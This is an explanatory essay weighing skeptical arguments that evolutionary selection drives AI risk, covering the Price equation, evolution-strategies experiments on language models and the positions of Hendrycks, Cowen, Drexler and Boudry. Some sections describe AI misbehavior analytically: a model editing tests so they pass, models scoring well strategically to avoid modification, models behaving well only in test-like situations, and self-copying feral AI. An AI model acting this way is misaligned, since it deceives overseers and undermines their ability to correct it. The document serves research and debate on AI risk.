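# Skeptical arguments that evolutionary selection is a weak driver of AI risk

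## The Darwinian argument and what selection requires

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers leave more copies become more common. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it does not require living things, and scholars have since applied it to ideas, languages and technologies. Some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that AI systems compete, that new systems are modeled on the winners, and that after many rounds the winners will be systems that protect and extend themselves at people's expense. Skeptics mostly accept that some kind of selection acts on AI, but they doubt that it is strong compared with deliberate design, or that it favors dangerous traits.

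Much of the debate concerns *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization. Hendrycks wrote for a wide audience and relied on stories and biological examples, so it takes some work to pick out the steps of his reasoning.

### Hendrycks's argument

1. Populations of AI systems vary, pass traits on to later systems, and contain variants that spread at different rates. Natural selection therefore acts on them.
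2. Competition among companies and among militaries makes natural selection a dominant force in AI development, strong enough to override much of what the builders intend.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish traits.
4. Advanced AI systems, or at least the most influential ones, will therefore tend to be selfish.

A selfish trait here is a disposition to preserve, spread or empower the system at the expense of the people it affects. In lecture slides of the same title, Hendrycks defines selfishness by behavior, not intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret, because people then have less control over the AI's inner workings. A research tool could meet that description without any tendency to keep itself running. This broad definition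 makes the third step easier to accept, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than the word "selfish" suggests.

Hendrycks illustrates the second step with a fictional story. Companies adapt AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to their particular needs and attach constraints. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may break the law only rarely, but it has more options and does better when lawbreaking is advantageous. Other companies copy what works. After months without needing to correct their agents, managers drop their checks for efficiency, and firms that hold back fall behind. Some developers may still build well-behaved agents, but on this account the others outcompete them.

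Late in the story, AI systems take over the development of new AI systems. Software can change as fast as the hardware allows, and Hendrycks imagines hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour, with millions or billions of generations within a human lifetime. People make all the choices in the first half of this story and almost none in the second.

Cooperation is common in nature, which is an obvious counterexample to the third step. Hendrycks replies in the slides by going through the known causes of cooperation. Animals help those who can return the favor, but a sufficiently advanced AI would gain nothing from trading favors with people. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems share very little information with humans, and he points to factory farming as an example of how a species treats distant kin. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but AI agents would probably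 form groups with one another and leave people out. These replies all assume that people have little left to offer, so they apply much less to the years in which AI systems still depend on people for electricity, hardware and customers.

Hendrycks is more confident in his slides than in his paper. He writes in the paper that natural selection "may be a dominant force", and in the slides that it "will dominate" the selection of the most influential AIs. He also claims in the slides that this argument, unlike others for AI risk, is a question of degree, because the conditions for selection hold and only its intensity remains open. He expects high intensity because he expects plenty of competition and variation. A skeptic who accepts this framing only has to show that selection is weak, not that it is absent.

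### Lewontin's conditions

The first step rests on *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Later writers have restated these more neatly as three conditions.

Variation means that members of a population differ. For example, two companies might further train the same base model, each on its own data, and end up with one assistant that asks permission before acting and another that acts without asking.

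Heredity means that later members of a population resemble the ones they came from. A developer may start the next assistant from the current one's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), reuse its design and training data, or train a new system to imitate its answers. With any of these methods, a cautious assistant's successor will probably be cautious too.

A variant's fitness is the number of copies or successors it is expected to leave, and differential fitness means that the differences between variants affect this number. If customers prefer the assistant that goes ahead, its maker will run more copies and build more products on it, and competitors will imitate it.

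Lewontin's wording of the heredity condition was slightly wrong, since it required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a simple counterexample. If height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproductive success. Only the trait has to be heritable. The resemblance can be weak, as long as parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations.

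These conditions are very easy to meet. AI meets them, but so do many other things. Hendrycks lists legal systems, musical genres and car designs among the things that evolve. In *The Selfish Machine*, two of his critics, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, also treat natural selection as a process that can occur in any material. Meeting the conditions is therefore little evidence of danger, and the argument depends mostly on its second and third steps.

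The conditions also don't specify how strong selection is. Lewontin points out that they don't even require a struggle over scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. He describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA, supplied with a copying enzyme, evolved without cells. One mutant strand resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. Fitness depends on the environment as much as on the trait. For an AI system, the environment includes customers, engineers and regulators, so an ability to evade checks might help the system spread in one market but make no difference in another, or even get it withdrawn.

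Godfrey-Smith makes two further points that bear on AI. He does not require variation to be random, as genetic mutation roughly is, although some earlier authors had. In his view, selection can act on variation that already leans in a useful direction, as the variation engineers produce does, but selection may then explain less of the outcome. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology, so his account also covers dog breeding.

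For AI risk, it matters a good deal who, if anyone, chooses which variants reproduce. In domestication, humans control which variants reproduce, whatever traits they select for. In blind selection, no agent chooses with foresight which variants to copy. Both processes satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they produce different kinds of animals.

### Three levels of selection

Lewontin's main point was that selection can act on several kinds of unit at once, and not always in the same direction. In the mold *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle inside the cell crowds out its normal counterpart. But a mold that contains only the mutant dies, so selection among whole organisms favors the normal type. Anyone who looked at only one level would predict the wrong result. AI development has at least three levels that are easy to confuse.

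The lowest is the change of parameters during training. In gradient training, a computer adjusts all of a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces a measured error or raises a reward. People often compare this to evolution, because both retain what scores well. But ordinary gradient training works on one model and changes it step by step. There are no rival variants leaving different numbers of offspring. (Some training methods do keep a population of candidates and copy the best ones, and those methods meet Lewontin's conditions in full.)

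Selection also occurs when laboratories and buyers choose among finished models. A laboratory may train several candidates, release one and discard the rest. Customers adopt some products and ignore others, and the successful designs get successors and imitators. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, Chrome spread, and Microsoft then built its replacement browser on Chrome's underlying technology. Lewontin's conditions clearly hold at this level, and people make the choices, though their competitors may leave them few options.

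At the third level, the systems copy themselves. A running agent might transfer its parameters to another machine, or launch altered versions of itself, and keep running without human approval. Such a system is a feral AI. Selection among feral systems could be blind, although an AI that planned its own successors would be acting somewhat like a breeder.

Evidence about selection at one level doesn't automatically apply to another. A buyer's preference for a capable assistant is no evidence that the assistant can survive on stolen hardware. The levels can also conflict, as they do in the mold. An agent that readily copies itself would multiply among running systems, but its developer might shut down the whole product line because of it. Hendrycks's account starts with laboratories and buyers and ends with self-copying systems, and much of what he has to establish is that one leads to the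 other.

### The Price equation and three meanings of "weak"

Population geneticists have a compact way to separate selection from other sources of change. George Price published it in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

For a population of AI models and a measurable trait, such as the tendency to resist shutdown, the symbols mean the following.

- z is the score of each model, and z̄ is the average score in the population.
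- Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is the fitness of each model, which in this equation is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if models with higher scores tend to leave more successors, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no linear relation between the two.
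- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between the average score of a model's successors and the score of the model itself.
- E is the average over all the models in the parent generation, so E(wΔz) gives more weight to changes in lines with many successors.

The average score in the next generation is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, since each model contributes in proportion to its number of successors. Subtracting z̄ and replacing E(wz) − w̄z̄ with Cov(w, z), which equals it by definition, gives the equation. The equation does not involve genes. It holds whenever every member of the new generation has a parent in the old one and we can tell which members came from which.

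The first term is selection, and the second is change during transmission, which covers whatever changes between a parent and its successors. In biology the second term is often small, because offspring resemble their parents apart from some genetic shuffling and a few mutations. In AI it includes the effects of design and retraining. If a laboratory retrains a model that resists shutdown and the next version resists less, average resistance falls even if every model in the population leaves the same number of successors.

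How a change is divided between the selection and transmission terms depends on what counts as an individual. If the individual is a product line, everything the laboratory does between one release and the next is transmission. If it is a single candidate model, the laboratory's decision to keep one candidate and discard nine is selection. Two people can therefore describe the same week of engineering differently and both be right, which is one reason people in this debate often misunderstand each other.

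With the equation in hand, the claim that selection is a weak driver of risk can mean three different things.

Calling selection weak can mean that the first term, the covariance between a trait and fitness, is small. This covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, so it is small if models hardly differ in the trait or if the trait hardly affects success. If every major developer trained its models to be about equally obedient, there would be little variation in obedience for competition to select from. As an example of strong selection, Lewontin cites pollen in evening primroses, where one gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over its alternative. Unopposed, that advantage would cut the frequency of the weaker gene tenfold in 2.3 generations.

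Selection can be strong even when the average level of selfishness doesn't change. Selfish models might leave far more successors while engineers retrain each new version, so that the second term (retraining) cancels the first (selection). This protection lasts only as long as people keep retraining the models and the retraining works.

It can also mean that selection is a weak cause of danger even if it is powerful, because the first term is negative for harmful traits. If buyers drop models that deceive them, for example, the covariance between deception and fitness is negative, and stronger competition makes models more honest.

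These claims need different evidence. A study of retraining can show whether it removes a bad trait, but showing whether buyers dislike the trait requires other evidence, such as a survey of buyers. The equation also gives the change per generation, and a generation has no fixed length. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that each split into two identical offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. Both types have the same number of offspring per individual, but the first population doubles each day while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the first takes over.

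### Cowen's request for a model

The Price equation is an accounting identity, so it yields no predictions without a reason to expect models with a given trait to leave more successors. Hendrycks cites the equation as grounds for extending Darwinism beyond biology but doesn't estimate its terms for AI.

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen responded in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics are both full of them. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and Cowen also asked how well tested a model should be before its author announces a figure like that.

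Cowen named two things that any model should include. The first is that, at least early on, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please. Some buyers may want ruthless agents, but Cowen doubted that most would, since most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. The second is that people can write principal-agent contracts, in which one party ties another's rewards to results. If AIs are indifferent to risk, such a contract might get the best possible performance from them. If they are averse to risk, they will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them, which lowers their fitness.

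Both suggestions are reasonable starting points for determining the sign of the covariance, but neither settles it. A system can please its user by being useful or by only appearing useful, and Hendrycks lists the false appearance of usefulness among the traits likely to spread. A model built to Cowen's specification would have to include how often users can tell the difference. Cowen did not build such a model either, so his post leaves the burden of proof with Hendrycks but does not show that the optimistic case is correct.

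### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a separate argument for expecting AI to seek power, and it doesn't depend on selection. It is the claim that many different goals give a capable agent reasons to survive and gain resources. An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to win chess tournaments would both fail if someone switched them off, and more computing power would help both. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs would have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their builders explicitly designed them not to. Boudry and Friederich quote him but set this argument aside to focus on natural selection.

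The Darwinian argument does not apply to a single AI system with no rivals, ancestors or successors, because a population of one has no covariance for the Price equation to measure. Instrumental convergence still applies in full, because it requires only an agent with goals and the ability to plan. It does not apply to systems that do not plan, but selection can still spread a self-preserving trait through them, as it has in plants.

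Hendrycks draws a similar contrast. He opposes the view that one fanatical optimizer destroys humanity, and argues instead that many agents compete and must balance their behavior to stay fit, so an individual agent will not necessarily hoard power. But some of the support in his paper comes from the other argument. In his account, agents develop self-preserving behavior because they cannot achieve their goals without continuing to function, which would be equally true of an agent with no competitors. This part of the worry would therefore remain even if selection proved to be weak.

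### Where the objections aim

The skeptics' objections attack different parts of the process.

| Part of the process | Objection |
|---|---|
| Source of change | Engineers cause most of the change in AI systems through design and gradient training, so transmission outweighs selection. |
| Who chooses | People decide which systems to copy, as breeders do, and can pick the tame ones. |
| What brings success | Laboratories and buyers reward useful and reliable systems, so selfish traits gain little or lose. |
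| Cost of copying | Advanced models need expensive hardware, so few systems could multiply on their own. |
| Length of a generation | Where a generation is a new model line, people have time to inspect one before they build the next. |

Boudry and Friederich focus on who does the selecting. Their objection depends on humans staying in control of selection, as they acknowledge in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). They agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if superintelligent systems began to reproduce without human supervision.

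## How much change comes from design and gradient training

Biological evolution depends on useful mutations, but most mutations are useless or harmful. A laboratory that wants a model to write better code can instead train it on code, and almost every adjustment pushes toward that aim. Some skeptics conclude that selection among AI systems matters little, because directed change is so much faster. In terms of the Price equation, the transmission term would be much larger than the selection term.

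### One gradient step and one round of selection

Take a model with a billion parameters that makes mistakes in arithmetic, and suppose its developers can improve it in either of two ways.

In a gradient step, a computer runs the model on a batch of problems and measures the error. It then works backward through the calculation to find, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Finally, it adjusts all billion parameters at once to reduce the error, each in proportion to its effect. For a small step of a given length, no other direction reduces the error faster. The procedure takes a few times as much computation as running the model on the batch.

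In a round of mutation and selection, the computer makes 1,000 copies of the model and adds a small random number to every parameter of every copy. It runs each copy on the same batch, keeps the one with the lowest error and deletes the rest. This procedure doesn't show which parameters matter. Picking one copy out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information (2^10 = 1,024), while the gradient provides a separate number for each of the billion parameters.

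The cosine of the angle between two steps measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if the steps point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The gradient step points in the best direction, and for small steps of equal length, progress is proportional to the cosine of the angle with that direction. A step with a cosine of 0.5 therefore makes half as much progress as the gradient step.

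*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits a random step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, which makes it easier to find the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, and each changes by an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The part along the gradient follows the same bell curve, so its typical size is 1. The whole step has a length of about 31,600, the square root of a billion, because the squared changes average 1 each. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/31,600, or 0.00003, in size, and half of all random steps point the wrong way.

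Among 1,000 random steps, the largest component along the gradient is the largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, which averages about 3.24. Each step has a length of about 31,600, so the best step's cosine with the gradient is about 3.24/31,600, or 0.0001. After 1,000 evaluations, the best copy has made about one ten-thousandth of the progress of a gradient step of the same length.

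Adding more copies barely helps, because the best random step improves very slowly as the number of steps grows. A million copies would raise the best step's cosine with the useful direction to only about 0.00015. The chance that a single random step reaches 0.001 is less than 1 in 10^200. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyper-ES* that, as the number of parameters grows, even the best step in a population approaches a right angle to the useful direction, unless the population grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

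### When the figures mislead

This calculation can make selection look weaker than it is, because it counts all movement against selection, including movement that makes no difference to the task. Suppose only 100 independent directions in the billion-dimensional space affect the model's arithmetic. Within those 100 directions, a random step has a length of about 10, of which about 1 lies along the gradient. The typical cosine is therefore 0.1, and the best of 1,000 steps reaches about 0.3. The model also moves a long way in the other directions, but this does no harm if they really don't matter.

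There is good evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model for a particular purpose, does not require searching the full space of the model's parameters. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that common language models could be fine-tuned about as well in a space of far fewer dimensions.

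The figures also assume an exact gradient, which is usually unavailable in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and receives a score. If a long answer scores one for being right and zero for being wrong, a tiny change to the parameters may not change the score. The training program then has to use a sample of answers to estimate how to change the parameters, and noise in that estimate removes part of the gradient's advantage.

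Keeping only the best copy also wastes the information in the other 999 scores. Methods called evolution strategies instead average all 1,000 random changes, weighting each by how far its copy scored above or below the mean. The useful parts add up while the irrelevant parts mostly cancel. By the formulas of Dailey and colleagues, the cosine of the averaged step is roughly the square root of the ratio of copies to parameters. With 1,000 copies and a billion parameters, that is 0.001, ten times the figure for the best single copy.

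### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, researchers had used evolution strategies on neural networks with at most a few million parameters, often with populations of 10,000 or more. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied them to every parameter of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with a population of only 30.

In each round, their program makes 30 noisy versions of the current model and has each one answer the training problems. It then calculates how many standard deviations each version's score is above or below the average. The next model is the current one plus a weighted average of the 30 random changes. Versions that scored below average get negative weights, so the model moves away from them. The program repeats this 500 times and never computes a gradient.

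The main test was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, one can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 puzzles and tested on 2,000 others. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that sample answers from the model and use gradients to make the high-scoring ones more likely. All methods learned from the same number of scored answers. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

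| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (30 answers per group) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
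| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed the reinforcement learning methods on every model, and in most cases needed less than a fifth as many scored answers to match them. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used one fixed set for evolution strategies, so the comparison was not biased toward their own method.

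Random variation plus scoring can clearly change a large model in useful ways, even though the figure of 0.00003, taken at face value, implies that it would fail completely. A skeptic therefore can't dismiss selection just by pointing to the number of parameters.

The size of evolution strategies' advantage is less certain. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a newer Qwen model and four tasks. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies led 78.6 to 74.5 percent on Countdown and only 76.5 to 74.9 percent on chemistry questions. Both comparisons are with reinforcement learning, where the gradient is a noisy estimate. Neither involves pretraining, the much larger first stage in which a model learns to predict text and the computer can calculate the gradient of the error directly.

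Pretraining also seems to make the random search possible. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to pretrained models and counted how often this improved their scores. In the Qwen2.5 family, improvements became more common as the models got larger. Gan and Isola also tried a cruder method than evolution strategies, in which they made 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the best 50 and took a vote among their outputs for each answer. This single round of selection mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

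Near an untrained network, by contrast, good solutions are extremely rare. Gan and Isola showed this in a small network that continues curves. Without pretraining, small random changes had almost no effect on the shape of its predictions, but after pretraining on many kinds of curve, some random variants continued a straight line well. Similarly, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining language models with evolution strategies takes large populations. So gradient training first moves the model to where improvements are common, and random variation can then find them.

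The number of copies needed after that is disputed. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that some earlier work succeeded with a single random change per round while other work needed about 30. They attribute most of the conflict to scoring. If answers count only as right or wrong, two copies can easily tie, and a tie gives no information about which copy is better. Model size matters too. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models three and six times as large, results with 16, 32 and 64 copies were much more similar.

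Evolution strategies also may not resemble natural selection closely. Dailey and colleagues found that for most of a training run, all 30 noisy copies of a model can perform worse than the model itself, even though the model improves from round to round. In those rounds, selecting the best copy to replace the model would make performance worse.

They explain that noise of this size damages every copy by a similar amount because the random steps are all about equally long. The remaining differences between the scores still show which directions are better, and averaging combines this information. When they reduced the noise until some copies did beat the parent, training made less progress because accidental differences between copies hid the real ones. When they moved the model a short way toward the best copy only, it still improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. Selection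 in the ordinary sense therefore explains part of the success, but the method also depends on subtracting the traits of the worse copies, which no natural population does.

The method also has side effects. Dailey and colleagues estimate that for every unit of movement in a useful direction, a model with 7 billion parameters moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, largely as a random walk. After training on four tasks in sequence, the evolution strategies model's score on a test of general knowledge had dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while the GRPO model finished at 78.3. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategies model scored higher, at 81.9 against 78.4. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting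 in LLMs*, also report significant loss of earlier abilities. Directions that are irrelevant to one task can matter for another, and possibly for safety.

Gu and colleagues combined gradient training with evolutionary selection. They first ran several very short gradient-based trainings, which gave them seven to ten useful directions, and then used an evolution strategy to search for the best mixture. For the smallest model, this meant searching over 960 numbers instead of half a billion. The result was about 1 percent better than GRPO, with 10 percent fewer gradient updates. The gain is small, but the design shows that directed change can make selection stronger. Selection works better when the variants are good, and here gradient training supplied the variants whose mixtures were selected. This exposes a weakness in the skeptics' objection, which assumes that directed change and selection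 are rivals.

### A worked example

Even when directed change is much faster than selection, its speed alone does not indicate where it leads. A small calculation with the Price equation shows why this matters.

Suppose two variants of an AI model are equally common. Each has a harm score, the fraction of test situations in which it acts against its users' interests. The milder variant scores 0.2 and the more harmful one 0.4, so the average is 0.3. The more harmful variant is slightly fitter, with a fitness of 1.1 against 0.9, so the mean fitness is 1.

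The selection term is the covariance of fitness and harm, which is the average of their products minus the product of their averages:

(0.9 × 0.2 + 1.1 × 0.4)/2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01

Selection therefore raises the average harm score by 0.01 per generation. If developers also retrain each successor and cut its score by 0.05, the transmission term is −0.05 and the total change is −0.04, so the average falls from 0.30 to 0.26 even though the harmful variant is spreading. If retraining cuts each score by only 0.005, the total change is +0.005 and the average rises to 0.305.

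The break-even point is a cut of 0.01. Harsher competition raises it. With fitness values of 0.5 and 1.5, selection adds 0.05 per generation, so the break-even cut is 0.05. But selection between these two variants can never push the average above 0.4, because neither variant scores higher. Going further requires new variants, which in AI development come mostly from training.

The second term, transmission, depends on how much retraining changes the harm score, not on the total amount of retraining. A laboratory might spend months making a model better at coding and alter a large share of its parameters without changing its harm score. The transmission term would then be zero, and the small effect of selection would determine the result.

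Training on unrelated tasks can make a model more harmful even when nobody intends it, because training steps are directed rather than random. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) shows that if fine-tuning moved a model in a random direction, the chance of a large overlap with a small group of directions important to safety would be exponentially small. Real fine-tuning systematically overlaps with those directions more than this predicts. If coding practice raised both harm scores in the example by 0.02, the average would rise by 0.03 per generation, and most of the increase would come from training.

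Developers can also only retrain against the harm they detect. Suppose retraining teaches both variants to behave well in the 5% of situations that resemble a safety test, but they behave worse elsewhere by the same amount. Measured harm would fall, while true harm would still rise by 0.01 per generation through selection. The Price equation correctly describes the change in whichever score is used, so it can't be used to detect a misleading score.

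### Drexler's claim

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a version of the objection that doesn't rely on speed. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Developers keep parameters that reduce training error, architectures that learn efficiently and procedures that reliably produce useful systems. An animal has to stay alive to reproduce, so survival shaped all of its abilities. An AI system can have successors without preserving itself, because people can build and copy it.

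Drexler supports this with two further differences. An organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations, while a poor intermediate state of a model still helps training find a better one. Useful inventions also pass freely between unrelated AI systems through publications and shared code, whereas bats had to evolve wings separately from birds. In addition, a modern AI product may consist of dozens of models that run briefly for one task, so it is often unclear what would count as the individual whose survival is at stake.

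Boudry uses the claim in his dispute with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned in the journal PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts can undergo Darwinian evolution. A gene has interests in a loose sense because its effects change how common it becomes. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such interest in deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. His opponents replied that deception already emerges from training. Boudry answered that training produces only the appearance of deception, much as a chatbot can declare its love without feeling any.

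Boudry's argument is more convincing for a finished model, whose parameters no longer change, than for one still in training. If a false answer earns a high score during training, the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar answers more likely, so the success of the deception affects how common it becomes. Boudry says this kind of feedback is missing, though here it acts on a tendency inside the model and not on a whole system. Such a tendency would be stored in the parameters, which Drexler lists first among the things selection acts on.

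Drexler says that AI systems are selected for pleasing people, as domestic animals were, and he expects this selection to do harm by producing systems that give people what they appear to want. He also notes that language models learn from texts by and about people who seek power and want to stay alive, and can reproduce those patterns. But he denies that a drive to survive emerges by default from current methods.

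### Training as selection

The strongest reply to the whole objection is that training itself selects for whatever gets rewarded, even without a population of competing models. In reinforcement learning, a single model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more common.

A model learning to repair software might earn a point whenever the repaired program passes its tests. At first, it tries an honest repair in 98 percent of attempts, and this works half the time. In the other 2 percent, it edits the tests so that they always pass. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the share of each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its average reward. Editing the tests earns twice as much as honest work, so the odds of editing double each round, from 2:98 to 4:98 after the first. After six rounds they are 128:98, and the model edits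 the tests in most of its attempts. Real training moves in smaller steps but in the same direction. The cheating spreads without anyone designing it and without companies or customers choosing between rival models.

Qiu and colleagues saw a mild case of this. They trained a model to give concise answers and scored it only on length. GRPO sometimes produced models that replied with a few nonsensical symbols, which scored well because they were short. A penalty for straying too far from the original model could prevent this. Evolution strategies never produced such models in their runs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a cheating solution earns a good average score only if many slightly altered versions of the model can cheat too. They used just two training prompts, so the difference may not hold elsewhere. Still, only the gradient method went wrong in this experiment, which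 is some evidence against treating directed change as the safe alternative to selection.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, extend this reasoning from behavior to motives. Their behavioral selection model has four steps.

1. A trained model contains many cognitive patterns, such as habits, rules of thumb and motivations, and these influence what it does.
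2. Its behavior has consequences. Some attempts earn more reward than others, and developers deploy some models and not others.
3. These consequences change how much influence each pattern has later. Training strengthens the patterns that contributed to rewarded behavior, and deployment gives the patterns in the chosen model more to do.
4. The patterns that end up with the most influence will therefore tend to be ones that cause behavior that gets them selected.

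How likely a pattern is to arise in the first place also matters, since training can't strengthen something that never occurs.

Models with very different motivations can do equally well in training. One model may pursue high scores for their own sake. Another may have no single aim, only a set of habits that together earn high scores. A third may pursue a goal unrelated to its task and do the task well for strategic reasons.

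In the strategic case, a motivation spreads by causing its own selection. Suppose a model in training has a weak desire for long-term control over computing resources. On some attempts, this desire leads it to reason that the developers would change it if it scored poorly but deploy it with its aim intact if it scored well, so it works hard and scores well. Training then strengthens the computations behind the good performance, including the desire and the reasoning that followed from it. The desire doesn't have to be useful for the task itself, as long as it produces good work whenever good work leads to selection.

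This reasoning is a case of instrumental convergence, but selection also plays a role. The model performs well because it plans, and training then strengthens the motive behind that performance. Almost any long-term goal could take the place of control over computing resources, because they would all lead to the same behavior during training. Rewarding good behavior therefore does little to distinguish between them.

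A sincere motive to help users would also earn high scores, as long as the reward matches what helps users. When the two diverge, a model motivated by the score has an advantage. In the software example, a model motivated only to help would refuse to edit the tests and would earn a lower score. Stronger training favors the score-seeking motive more heavily. Better tests that catch the editing would remove the advantage.

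The behavioral selection model doesn't show that dangerous motives are common. A strategic motive has to appear before training can strengthen it, and a simple habit of doing the task may be much easier to learn. If both earn the same reward, the habit could prevail because it arises first. Drexler would add that people often forget a condition for instrumental reasoning, which is that the system must act on long-term goals and not merely reason about them. Most training tasks are short and don't require such goals. On the other hand, his remark about human texts suggests that weak strategic motives could first come from training data, since a model could learn ambition from descriptions of ambitious people.

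Strong design therefore moves much of the danger into training rather than removing it. Granting this still weakens Hendrycks's argument, which needs competition between AI systems to override what their builders intend. If training shapes these systems more than competition does, a harmful trait is more likely to come from a badly chosen reward than from the survival of the most ruthless product. Developers have more control over a reward than over a market, and they can change it and train again. But they have to notice the problem first, and they would have little reason to look if a model performed well in order to be selected.

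## Human control over which systems are copied

After training, someone must decide whether to release a model, run more copies of it and build the next one on it. Boudry and Friederich base their objection on this decision in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that blind selection among superintelligent ones could be a grave danger. But they think Hendrycks gets from the first claim to the second only by changing what he means by natural selection. While people choose which systems to copy, selection favors the traits those people want, and few people want AI systems to be selfish.

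### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith represents each population as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties of the population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves. Wild animals are close to what he calls the paradigm cases, and other populations are more marginal.

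Boudry and Friederich give several marginal cases of evolutionary selection. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate. Empires grow at one another's expense but never have distinct offspring. Cells in a growing body multiply at different rates, but not because some are fitter than others.

The table compares AI development with the paradigm cases. Boudry and Friederich list reproductive specialization, smoothness and the source of success as dimensions but don't say where AI falls on them, so those three entries are inferences from how companies build and sell models.

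| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Nearly perfect, with most variation added on purpose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, since engineers can redesign a whole system |
| Lines of descent | Separate branches | Tangled, since companies borrow from one another |
| Reproductive specialization | Only egg and sperm cells pass on traits | New copies come from stored parameters, and a running copy normally leaves no successors |
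| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | A small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness | Fairly smooth for test scores near a trained model, less clear for sales |
| Source of success | The individual's own features | Partly the model's features, partly its maker's marketing and distribution |
| Direction | No one plans the variation or the selection | People plan much of both |

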